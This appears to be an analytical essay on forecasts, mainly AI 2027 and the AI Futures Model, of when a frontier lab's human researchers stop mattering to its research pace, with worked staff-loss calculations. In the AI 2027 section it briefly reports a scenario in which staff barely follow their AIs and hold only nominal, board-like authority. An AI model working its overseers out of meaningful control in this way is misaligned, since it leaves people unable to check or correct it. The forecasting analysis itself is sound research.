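# Forecasts of when human staff become marginal to a frontier AI lab's research pace

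## What it would mean for human researchers to become marginal

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Suppose nine in ten of the researchers at one of these labs left, but its AI systems, data and computing power stayed. How much more slowly would its AI improve? AI already does a good deal of the labs' research work, and several groups forecast when it will do the coding, and later the rest of the research, without people. These forecasts mostly give dates for milestones, so readers have to infer how much losing staff would slow a lab down.

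The *staff-loss effect* is the percentage by which a lab's research pace would fall if a given share of its human researchers left and everything else stayed the same. Research pace is the rate at which the lab improves its AI systems, measured against a stated earlier rate. For example, if a lab moves at twice its 2024 pace with all its researchers and would move at 1.5 times its 2024 pace with a tenth of them, the staff-loss effect is 25%. Researchers are *marginal* if losing 90% of them would lower research pace by less than 10%. This threshold is a working convention for comparing the forecasts, not an industry standard, and a stricter or looser one would be just as defensible.

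The closest published definition comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she defines full automation of AI research as the point where the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress. She calls that number pretty arbitrary, and so is 10%. Her definition removes everybody and allows a bigger loss. Keeping a tenth of the staff matters more than it may seem, because those few people might be enough to cover whatever AI still does badly.

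The scenario assumes that the lab hires nobody to replace the staff who leave, and that those staff take no undocumented knowledge with them. Neither assumption would hold in a real walkout. New hires would reduce the effect of the departures over time, while the loss of undocumented knowledge could make the first months much worse.

People who add nothing to a lab's research pace may still make decisions and provide oversight, such as by choosing what the lab builds and checking how its AI behaves. The staff-loss effect does not measure these contributions.

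### How a lab makes progress

A lab can improve its AI by training it with more computing power (*compute*) or by finding better software, meaning algorithms and data that get more ability out of the same compute. Forecasters combine the two as *effective compute*, which is training compute times software efficiency. A lab that doubles its training compute and halves the compute it needs to reach a given level of ability has four times the effective compute. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this measure depends on the choice of test, because two systems can only be called equally capable relative to some test of capability. They also doubt that a single figure for training compute still determines how good a system is.

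Researchers work mostly on the software. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, splits this work into choosing experiments and carrying them out. Carrying them out means writing the code, running it and watching for problems. Choosing them takes *research taste*, which is skill at setting directions, picking the experiments worth running and learning the right thing from the results.

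In their rough picture of a typical month, most of the lab's compute goes into one big training run. Teams share the rest, called the *experiment compute*, and each team does about one small training run a week. Between those runs, individual researchers try things at a tiny scale, mostly to find bugs. Ideas that survive get a small run, then a larger one, and the best end up in the big run. The chips rarely sit idle, since one team's experiment is running while another team writes code or argues about its results.

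This is why faster coding speeds up a lab's research by much less. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast that if AI made coding about 100 times faster, software research as a whole would go only about 5 times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Even that fivefold speedup depends on the lab changing how it works once code takes almost no effort to write. It could lend all its experiment compute to its best team for a while, design smaller experiments, or catch bugs before they ruin a run. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how much each change would help, multiplied the guesses to get 5.8, and settled on 5. They say the true figure could be much higher or lower.

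### Labour, compute and research output

A common way to write all this down is

*R = L^α × C^β*

where *R* is research output, *L* is research labour, *C* is experiment compute, and the exponents α and β set how much each one matters. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. If labour quadruples and compute stays put, output rises by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.15. Redwood, an AI safety research group, also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and those would give about 1.5 and 2.6, so the choice is hardly a detail. The equation describes pace at a single moment and ignores the way ideas get harder to find. Redwood trusts it only for changes of less than about thirtyfold. It is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, a larger simulation by the group behind AI 2027.

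*Labour uplift* is how many times more research labour the staff and AI supply together than the same staff would supply without AI. It can be measured as parallel or serial uplift. A parallel uplift of 4 is equivalent to having four times as many employees, while a serial uplift of 4 is equivalent to having the same employees do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. A serial uplift is worth more than a parallel uplift of the same size, because a bigger workforce has to coordinate and some steps can't start until others finish. A spot check in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) suggests that, for coding, the serial figure is roughly the square root of the parallel one. By that rule of thumb, a hundred times as many coders would be worth about the same as the existing coders working ten times as fast.

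Redwood's exponent of 0.55 applies to serial labour, but a walkout reduces parallel labour, because it removes people without changing the speed of those who remain. If the square-root rule held for research in general, which is far from certain, the exponent on headcount would be about half of 0.55, and ten times as many people would produce slightly less than twice the output.

By the same equation, with a labour exponent of 0.55, output falls by less than the 10% threshold only if labour stays above about 83% of its old level. With an exponent of 0.3, the figure is about 70%. After nine in ten researchers have gone, AI and the remaining tenth would have to supply at least that share of the labour everyone used to supply.

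The *progress multiplier* is how many times faster AI research advances because of AI help, after accounting for limits on compute. It is usually smaller than labour uplift. Kokotajlo and Lifland count only software progress, and give a lab a multiplier of 5 if one week of work with AI achieves as much as five weeks without any AI from after 2024. Redwood also estimates the effect on overall AI progress, about a third of which it credits to bigger training runs. On that accounting, a fourfold serial uplift speeds up research by a factor of about 2.15 and overall progress by a factor of about 1.75.

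People often confuse faster overall progress with higher employee productivity. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that making overall progress 1.7 times faster is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times more productive. With Redwood's figures, speeding up overall progress that much would take a serial uplift of about 3.7.

### The milestones

Most of the forecasts predict when AI will reach at least one of three milestones. The oldest is the **superhuman coder** (SC), the main milestone in the AI 2027 forecasts. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it as an AI system that a company could use, with 5% of its compute budget, to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers. Each agent must finish coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

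The definition of a superhuman coder (SC) covers carrying out experiments, but not thinking them up or ranking them. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first SC to have at least the research taste of a median frontier researcher, but did not require it. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the 25th percentile. In their main case, elite human scientists are still in charge after SC arrives, each directing large teams of agents.

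In the AI Futures Model, an AI is an **Automated Coder** (AC) if, placed in a present-day lab with 5% of the lab's compute, it would be as productive at coding on its own as the lab's human coders would be without AI. This milestone does not require thirtyfold speed and numbers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives a plainer version, in which the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

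The **Superhuman AI Researcher** (SAR) adds research taste. The 2025 *Takeoff Forecast* required AI that does the whole job of the best human researcher, again 30 times faster and with 30 times as many agents. The AI Futures Model's definition is less demanding. Its SAR must be an Automated Coder and must also, using 1% of the company's compute, match the research taste of a human staff whose members were all as skilled as its best one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues describe this SAR as roughly the point where a company would rather fire all its researchers and rely on AI than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

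### Why a lab can pass a milestone and still need its staff

AC and the newer SAR both set AI working alone against people working alone, or ask which of the two a company would sooner give up. The staff-loss question sets a full staff with AI against a small staff with the same AI. If *f*(people, AI) stands for what a lab gets done, the Automated Coder test for coding is

*f*(nobody, AI) ≥ *f*(everybody, no AI)

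and the test for marginal researchers is

*f*(a tenth of the staff, AI) > 0.9 × *f*(everybody, AI).

The first can hold when the second is far from true. Take a research job with ten equal parts, which the staff would finish in ten days without AI. AI does nine of the parts in minutes but is poor at the last one, such as working out whether a surprising result is real or comes from a bug, and needs ten days to get it right alone. AI alone then takes as long as the staff alone, so the lab has reached the milestone. Together, the staff do the hard part in one day and AI does the rest, so the job takes one day, and losing the staff would slow the lab down by 90%.

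A remaining tenth of the staff might keep the lab close to full speed if the hard part of the work is judgement that a few good people can supply for the whole lab, but not if it takes many people.

The forecasters' own figures follow the same pattern. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated how much AI would be speeding up coding by the time the Automated Coder milestone is reached. Kokotajlo's median was 20 times, and the full model gave 32. By definition, an AI that only just qualifies as an Automated Coder is no more productive alone than the human coders are alone. Taken literally, this means that coders and AI together would then do 20 to 32 times as much coding as AI would by itself. Losing the coders would slow research by less than that, because experiments also wait on compute, and AI would keep improving after the milestone. Even so, human coders would be far from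 marginal when the milestone is reached.

Cotra defines three milestones for AI in a field. AI reaches *adequacy* when it can first make any progress at all with no people involved, *parity* when losing the AI would slow the field more than losing all the people would, and *supremacy* when removing the people would speed the field up. She expects people still to be better than AI at many important subtasks when parity arrives, so losing them would still slow the field a lot. The two losses don't have to add up to 100%. In her farming example, yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, and by 100% without people, because the machines need people to operate them.

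The same reasoning applies to figures for how much of the work AI does. OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That ratio is equally consistent with the agents' work stopping within a week of the last person leaving and with it continuing at nearly the same pace.

A lab's speed is also a poor guide to whether its researchers have become marginal, because a lab could progress at twice its historical rate and still depend on them completely. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly caused by AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's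 progress at about twice its historical rate, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

SAR comes much closer to what the staff-loss question is meant to measure. If AI does all the coding and also has the taste of the lab's best researcher, it is hard to see what the average researcher adds, and the AI Futures Project describes SAR as making all human researchers obsolete. That is a reasonable expectation, but it goes further than the definition, which still compares AI alone with people alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves suggest one way people might still be useful. Copies of the same AI may share blind spots, and they guessed, wildly by their own account, that this could reduce a lab's research speed by anywhere from 5% to more than 70%. A few people who think differently might recover some of that speed.

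## The AI 2027 scenario and its dates for replacing human researchers

In April 2025, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month story about a fictional lab called OpenBrain. The lab is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. Unusually for a forecast, AI 2027 estimates the effect of removing all of the lab's human researchers, which in June 2027 would slow its research by half.

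### OpenBrain's staff, month by month

In early 2026 OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. Its system, Agent-1, codes quickly but is bad at long tasks, and AI 2027 compares it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. By January 2027 Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but its research taste only matches a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist's. Algorithmic progress is now three times as fast as it would be without AI, and each researcher in effect manages a team of AIs.

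Agent-3 is the superhuman coder (SC) and arrives in March 2027. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working 30 times as fast. The company keeps its engineers because managing the copies takes skills that Agent-3 lacks, such as research taste.

In May, a government contract requires security clearances, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires some staff who are foreign, have suspect political views or are sympathetic to AI safety. AI 2027 calls the loss "only somewhat costly" because so much of the work is automated, but gives no figure.

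In June, "most of the humans at OpenBrain can't usefully contribute anymore." Some don't realise this and do harm by micromanaging their AI teams. The best researchers no longer write code, but some of their taste and planning skills are still hard for the AIs to copy. But when they suggest an idea, the AIs often reply with a report saying they tested it three weeks ago and found it unpromising. These researchers work in shifts around the clock, knowing that their labour will matter for only a few more months.

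The progress multiplier in June is 10, so without any people it would be about 5. AI 2027 attributes about half of all AI progress to extra compute, which a walkout wouldn't affect, so the lab's overall pace would fall slightly less, by about 45%. That is far too much for the staff to count as marginal, and it also fails Cotra's looser 25% test. The 50% figure is a judgement written into the story, not the output of a model.

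If only nine in ten people left, the effect would depend on who stayed. Research might barely slow if the best tenth stayed, and losing the micromanagers might even help. If people left at random, the lab would keep only about a tenth of the researchers who still mattered, and the slowdown could approach the full 50%.

June 2027 is three months after the superhuman coder (SC) and two months before the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), Agent-4. By September, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast. The staff can barely follow what is going on. AI 2027 compares their relationship to the AIs with a board of directors' relationship to its company, which suggests that they still hold authority but add almost nothing to the pace of research.

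### From superhuman coder to superhuman researcher

The takeoff supplement assumes that a superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027 and forecasts what comes next. For each gap between two milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need to cross it by improving software alone, with no AI help and no extra training compute. They then divided that time by the progress multiplier, which rises as the lab crosses the gap.

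AI 2027 lists two milestones after the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) exceeds the best human researcher by more than that researcher exceeds the median one. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Median forecast, given SC in March 2027 | Progress multiplier | Median time for people alone to reach the next milestone |
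|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | March 2027 | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all |
| SAR | August 2027 | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| SIAR | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| ASI | December 2027 | April 2028 | 2,000 | – |

The gap that matters most for human researchers is the one between a superhuman coder (SC) and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first SC would already be a SAR, leaving no gap. They gave a 25% chance that the AI would only need new training tasks that need no more compute than the old ones, which people could build in about two years. They gave 30% to the new tasks needing much more compute and 30% to the gap being a scientific rather than an engineering problem, and guessed about five years for each. The combined median is about 3.5 years.

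The multiplier starts at 5 and grows exponentially to 25. If *p* is the share of the gap that the lab has crossed, the multiplier is 5 × 5^*p*, and the calendar time is

*t* = 3.5 years × ∫₀¹ d*p* / (5 × 5^*p*) ≈ 3.5 × 0.1 = 0.35 years,

or a little over four months. The average multiplier over the gap is therefore about 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, which also samples the uncertainty, gave a median of 0.3 years and a one-in-ten chance of more than about 11 months. If the multiplier stayed at 5 all the way, the same work would take more than eight months.

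The evidence for a multiplier of 25 is thin. Kokotajlo and Lifland first multiplied a list of guessed speedups, got 417, and rejected it as too high. Two other methods gave 26 and 24. The estimate of 24 came from a survey of five current or former employees of frontier labs, who estimated how much faster AI would progress if their company had 30 AI copies of each person, all working 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this average to convert overall progress into software progress, then multiplied by 2.5 because every SAR would be as good as the best researcher.

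They were surprised that the two methods agreed so well, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks because both methods use the same factor of 2.5. That factor comes from one informal survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

Critics have also questioned the later gaps. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out that the human-only times add up to well over a century, which the scenario fits into nine months. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time, so a multiplier of 250 or 2,000 is possible only if almost no part of research stays slow. This is a serious objection to the dates for superintelligence, but it matters less for the dates when OpenBrain's staff become marginal, because most of them stop being useful while the multiplier is still about 10.

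### What the authors expected

The scenario's timeline is close to what its authors considered most likely (their mode). Their medians, the dates by which they gave a milestone a 50% chance of having arrived, were later because they saw a real chance that AI would take much longer. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median in April 2025 was 2028 for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Eli Lifland's median for the same milestone was 2031. His median for the superhuman coder (SC) was 2030, three years after OpenBrain gets one in the scenario.

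Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 until that February. In a discussion of *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, one of the team recalled that by then it was too late to rewrite the whole story to happen a year later. The front page carried a footnote about the difference, but several newspapers later reported that the authors had been confident of 2027, and then treated their longer medians as a retreat.

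### Errors in the date for superhuman coders

The case for a superhuman coder (SC) as early as 2027 rests on a separate timelines forecast by Lifland and Jurkovic. The forecast's simpler method extends a trend that METR measured in AI's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that an AI can complete at a given success rate (here 80%). In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the forecast's model and its code.

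One of titotal's targets was the version of the trend in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then all the doublings there could ever be take

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years whatever its starting length, so an AI limited to nanosecond-long tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage hour-long tasks.

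In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project defended the curve by arguing that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so the trend has to bend upwards at some point. This is a fair argument that the horizon eventually becomes infinite, but it doesn't show that 45 months is about right. The project now thinks it should have given upward-bending curves more than its original 45% weight. It also accepted titotal's point that many different curves fit the past data and lead to very different futures.

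The model assumes that AI speeds up research more and more on the way to the SC. titotal also found that, when run backwards, the model implied AI had already sped up research since 2022 by far more than the authors believed. The cause was largely a bug, and fixing it made the median date for the SC about nine months later. The corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few of the authors' own, moved the SC date in Lifland's version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%, which is a big drop but still leaves 2027 plausible.

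A larger revision followed in December 2025, when the group replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model. With median settings, the forecast date for the SC moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed about two of those five years to changes in how it modeled AI's help with research before the SC arrives. The old model left out diminishing returns, so an AI that doubled research speed would have doubled the growth rate of software efficiency forever, even as new ideas became harder to find. It also set the interim speedups too high, and the bug explained only half of that excess.

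Including experiment compute as an input added roughly another year, since the old model had treated labour as the only input to software progress. Slower expected growth in compute and staff added about a year, as did new estimates of other parameters, mostly for time horizons.

Leaving out experiment compute overstates the value of both AI and human labour. If output were proportional to labour, halving labour would halve output, but with Redwood's exponent of 0.55, output would fall by about a third. Including compute therefore pushes the SC further away and also means that losing a given share of a lab's labour reduces output less.

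### How the scenario has held up

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events up to the end of 2025. They found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most qualitative predictions were on schedule. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

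The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* averages within categories first because, according to a footnote, 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute, which it treats as a less central measure of progress. A plain average over individual predictions gives 75%.

In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note raising the figure to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. In the scenario, most of OpenBrain's staff stop being useful in June 2027, 26 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 26 months become 40, which moves the date to roughly August 2028. At 70–90%, it falls roughly between September 2027 and May 2028. This calculation assumes that real progress stays at a constant fraction of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so in February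 they added several months to the dates they had calculated this way.

The measure closest to the staff-loss question was well below 65%. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI was speeding up software research at the end of 2025 only about as much as they had originally estimated for the start of the year. Most of the shortfall came from setting that early-2025 estimate too high. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that this happened because the scenario came out before METR published its study finding that AI tools slowed programmers down. Lifland and Kokotajlo still saw significant progress during the year, mostly in coding and less in other parts of AI research.

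## The AI Futures Model, in which AI replaces coders first and researchers second

The AI Futures Model has separate terms for coding, research taste and experiment compute, so one can remove the human staff from its equations and calculate how much research remains. The staff-loss figures below come from that calculation and are not forecasts by the AI Futures Project. They suggest that software research would slow by about half if all the staff left on the day the Automated Coder (AC) arrived. If they left after the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrived, research would hardly slow, although that result depends heavily on what the model leaves out.

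### From computing power to coding labour

The model starts from effective compute, *E*, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, *S*. As *E* rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. The share follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of *E*, so it climbs slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

The AI Futures Project deliberately made the curve level off slightly above 100%, although a real share can't exceed 100%. A curve that levelled off at exactly 100% would never reach it, so people would always be better than AI at some important coding tasks, which the project considers unrealistic. It may well be right, but this means that the complete replacement of coders is an assumption of the model rather than a result.

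The labour that goes into a single coding task, *i*, is

*G*ᵢ = *H*ᵢ + *η*ᵢ × *K*ᵢ

where *H*ᵢ is human labour, *K*ᵢ is the compute that runs AI coders on the task, and *η*ᵢ is how much labour the AI supplies per unit of compute. *η*ᵢ stays at zero until effective compute reaches the level that the task requires, and then grows as a power of *E*. Within a task, then, human and AI labour simply add up.

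Across tasks they don't. Total coding labour is

*L* = (∫₀¹ *G*ᵢ^ρ d*i*)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −2,

where the integral runs over all coding tasks. If ρ were 1, *L* would be a plain total, and extra labour on one task could make up for a shortage on another. At −2 it mostly can't. Writing code a thousand times faster is of limited use to a lab that still needs days to find each bug. The model assumes that the lab assigns its people and its AI to tasks in the best possible way.

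Take a lab with one unit of human coding labour, spread evenly over all tasks, so that *L* = 1. Now AI learns half of the tasks and does them so cheaply that they stop holding anything up. Everyone moves to the other half, where each task gets two units of labour instead of one, and

*L* = (½ × 2⁻²)^(−1/2) ≈ 2.83.

If AI could do nine-tenths of the tasks this cheaply, the staff would all work on the remaining tenth and *L* would be about 32. Most of the gain comes late, when the whole staff can work on the few tasks AI can't do.

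*L* measures parallel labour. The model turns it into serial labour by taking roughly its square root:

*L*ₛ = *L*^0.5.

A lab that has automated half of its coding tasks has 2.83 times as much parallel labour as before but only 1.68 times as much serial labour.

### From coding labour to better software

The model combines coding labour and experiment compute into experiment throughput, *X*:

*X* = [*w* × *C*^*r* + (1 − *w*) × *L*ₛ^*r*]^(1/*r*), with *r* = −0.155.

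Here *C* is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, which assumes that ten times the chips deliver only about 4.5 times the useful results. The weight *w* sets how much compute matters relative to labour. With *r* slightly below zero, compute and labour can partly substitute for each other, but fixed compute limits how fast a lab can go, however many coders it has. Redwood's simpler equation doesn't include this limit.

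The ceiling on how much coding labour alone can speed up research is uncertain. The AI Futures Model's 90% range for the speedup from unlimited coding labour runs from 2 times to about 200 times. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 20 times, which corresponds to a *w* of about 0.63. The calculations below use that value, although it is inferred from the range and is not a published default. With compute unchanged, the lab's 1.68 units of serial labour then give an experiment throughput of 1.21, so automating half of all coding speeds up experiments by about a fifth.

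Research effort, *R*, is throughput times research taste, *T*:

*R* = *T* × *X*.

The median researcher has a taste of 1, and in the original settings a top researcher has 3.7. A lab with twice the taste gets twice as much out of the same experiments. If the example lab's taste hasn't changed, its research effort also grows by a factor of 1.21.

Research effort then improves the software:

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − *d*) × *R*,

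where *d* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The AI Futures Project's median value in December 2025 was about 0.315. At that value, each time software efficiency doubles, the same research effort produces growth about 20% slower than before. The example lab's software at first improves 21% faster than it would have without AI. By the time its efficiency has doubled, growth is down to 97% of the original rate, and the benefit of automating half of its coding has gone.

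But by then effective compute has also doubled, so AI can do more of the coding and the chain starts again. Since August 2026 the model has included a delay at this point, because a lab has to train a new AI system before better software makes its AI more capable. The delay makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

### Why coders go first

The AI Futures Project divides the forecast into three stages, though the same equations apply throughout. The first stage ends with the Automated Coder and the second with SAR. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

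The first stage was originally based on METR's time-horizon trend. The AI Futures Project adjusts that trend for slower growth in compute and hiring, for AI's help with research, and for its view that time horizons eventually become infinite. The model uses the trend only to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs.

Time horizon is a poor basis for forecasting the Automated Coder, because no one can say what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two alternatives, one based on lab revenue and one on coding uplift, which it prefers. In the simple version of the uplift method, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time and 20 when the Automated Coder arrives, so uplift minus 1 would grow from 1 to 19, a little over four doublings. The three methods gave similar dates,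 which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. They weren't fully independent, however, since Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters.

The throughput equation gives the best argument for putting taste second. Once AI does most of the coding, experiment compute limits the lab's progress, and more coding labour adds little. In the example, going from 2.83 to 32 units of coding labour raises throughput only from 1.21 to 1.80. Taste multiplies throughput and has no such limit, so it becomes the main source of progress. How long the second stage lasts depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste already is when the Automated Coder arrives, and how fast that taste improves.

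Taste also determines whether progress speeds up or slows down in the third stage. In the December 2025 median settings, AI's taste doubles each time software efficiency grows about 16-fold. Ideas become about 2.4 times harder to find over the same period, which more than cancels the doubled taste, so each doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, the doublings speed up instead. These figures assume that the lab gets no more compute and that only taste improves. An earlier model by Davidson and Houlden expresses such gains as extra parallel workers, which the AI Futures Project considers a much less natural unit than the quality of taste.

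METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) instead treats research taste and software engineering as one skill, which means it doesn't cover what happens after SAR. Coding and taste might be two ends of a single range, from small tasks to large ones. If so, there may never be a long period in which AI has replaced the coders but not the people who direct them.

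According to the AI Futures Project, preliminary results from P-Zero Research put Anthropic's Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste, at least on tasks whose answers can be checked. No Automated Coder existed at the time. Lifland responded with an increase of about 10% in his estimate of how fast AI gains research taste.

Only some of the model's parameters are based on data, and the rest are guesses. Kokotajlo trusts the model's forecast of when coding will be fully automated more than its forecast of what happens afterward.

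### If the coders left when the Automated Coder arrived

Coding uplift at the Automated Coder milestone is 32 in the full model and 20 in Kokotajlo's estimate. His estimate is lower because he thinks the model leaves out some inefficient uses of AI.

These numbers are for parallel uplift, because the model calculates uplift from total coding labour, *L*, before taking the square root. The August update calls uplift a "speedup factor", which sounds serial, but the dates also fit the parallel reading. In Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, serial uplift reached about 10 in May 2030, some months after his median date for the Automated Coder, late 2029. An uplift of 32 a few months earlier is plausible if it is parallel, since that equals a serial uplift of about 5.7, but not if it is serial.

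The calculation gives the AI the same budget, 5% of a present-day lab's compute, with and without people. Under the 32-fold figure, the lab has 32 units of coding labour with everyone present and 1 with no coders, because the AI alone only matches the coders alone. Removing the coders therefore cuts coding labour by 97%, or by 95% under Kokotajlo's figure of 20.

The effect of removing nine coders in ten is harder to work out, because two different labs fit the same description. In one, AI does nine-tenths of coding tasks using almost no resources but is bad at the rest, so everyone who can code works on the remaining tenth. The people contribute about 31 of the 32 units and AI contributes 1, so a tenth of the people plus the AI produce 3.1 + 1 = 4.1 units. No lab that fits the description can produce less, because coders have diminishing returns in the model, and the first tenth of them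 must therefore add at least a tenth of what all of them add.

In the other lab, AI is almost useless at just 1% of tasks and good, but not unlimited, at the rest. Without staff, it still produces only 1 unit of coding labour, because that 1% limits total output. A full staff easily covers those tasks and spends most of its time adding a little to the others. Cutting the staff to a tenth lowers coding labour only from 32 to 30, because the remaining staff can still nearly cover the tasks AI does badly.

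Here is what each departure does to experiments, with experiment compute unchanged and a ceiling of 20:

| Coders who remain | Coding labour (*L*) | Serial labour (*L*ₛ) | Experiment throughput (*X*) | Fall in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32 | 5.7 | 1.80 | – |
| A tenth, with AI bad at 10% of tasks | 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.29 | 29% |
| A tenth, with AI almost useless at 1% of tasks | 30 | 5.5 | 1.78 | 1% |
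| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 44% |

So coders as a group are far from marginal when the Automated Coder arrives, but nine in ten of them might already be, depending on how AI's weaknesses are spread across tasks. The AI Futures Model has a parameter for this, which sets whether AI masters the tasks all at once or takes much longer to master some difficult ones. We can't tell from the published uplift figures which of the two labs is more realistic, because both have the same uplift.

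The loss also depends on the ceiling, which is how much unlimited coding labour could speed up research. If the ceiling were 2-fold, losing every coder would cut throughput by about 15%. If it were 200-fold, the loss would be about 60%. For the lab in the table's second row, the same two ceilings give losses of about 8% and 41%. Treating the 32-fold uplift as serial changes that row's loss only from 29% to 27%, but losing every coder would then cut throughput by 66%.

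Two things could push these figures in opposite directions. The Automated Coder's definition refers to a present-day lab, but by the time the AI exists, labs will probably have more compute to run it on. Three times the compute would let AI alone supply three units of coding labour rather than one, so losing its human coders would slow the lab less. Lifland points out, however, that a lab with a huge supply of labour could switch to research that needs less compute. That would make coding labour, and therefore human coders, more valuable, but the model doesn't account for it.

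### If the other researchers left too

The table covers only coding, but people also choose the experiments. The model replaces every researcher whose taste in experiments is worse than the AI's with the AI, then uses the average taste of the resulting group as the lab's taste.

Suppose the AI has the taste of a median researcher when the Automated Coder arrives. The lab's average taste would be about 1.09 without AI and 1.23 with AI in place of the weaker half of the staff. With AI alone it would be 1, so losing the whole staff would cut taste by about 18%. The loss of taste and of all human coding would together cut research effort by about 55%. If a third of the lab's usual progress comes from bigger training runs, as Redwood assumes, overall progress would fall by about 44%.

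The effect of losing nine in ten researchers is again less clear. If they left at random and AI replaced them, average taste would drop from 1.23 to 1.02, or about 17%. If the remaining tenth chose all the experiments instead, the average wouldn't change, because the model gives a lab with ten researchers the same taste as a lab with a thousand equally good ones. The model has no term for how many experiments one person can think about in a day, so it can show what good judgement is worth but not how many people a lab needs to supply it.

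One of the model's forecasts that bears on these numbers has already turned out too low. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up overall progress there by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of at least that much acceleration by November.

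The calculation above also gives 1.7 for a fully staffed lab on the day the Automated Coder arrives, which may be a coincidence. Throughput is 1.80 times its level without AI and taste about 1.12 times, which makes software research about twice as fast and overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic may be much closer to the Automated Coder than the model implied. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7, AI had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026 in the median case. Alternatively, coding help may speed up research more than a ceiling of 20 allows, in which case losing the coders would slow progress more than the table shows.

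### Why nobody is needed at the Superhuman AI Researcher

Human coders lose importance quickly after the Automated Coder arrives. In the lab where AI starts out bad at a tenth of coding tasks, human coders keep supplying about 31 units of coding labour while the AI's contribution grows from 1 unit. Once the AI supplies about 25 units, losing nine in ten human coders reduces throughput by less than 10%.

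A serial uplift of 10 is equivalent to a parallel uplift of about 100, of which the AI would supply 69 and people 31. Losing every coder would then reduce throughput by only about 5%. Under Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, the lab reaches this uplift only around half a year after the Automated Coder, though the timing is rough because it combines figures from two versions of the model.

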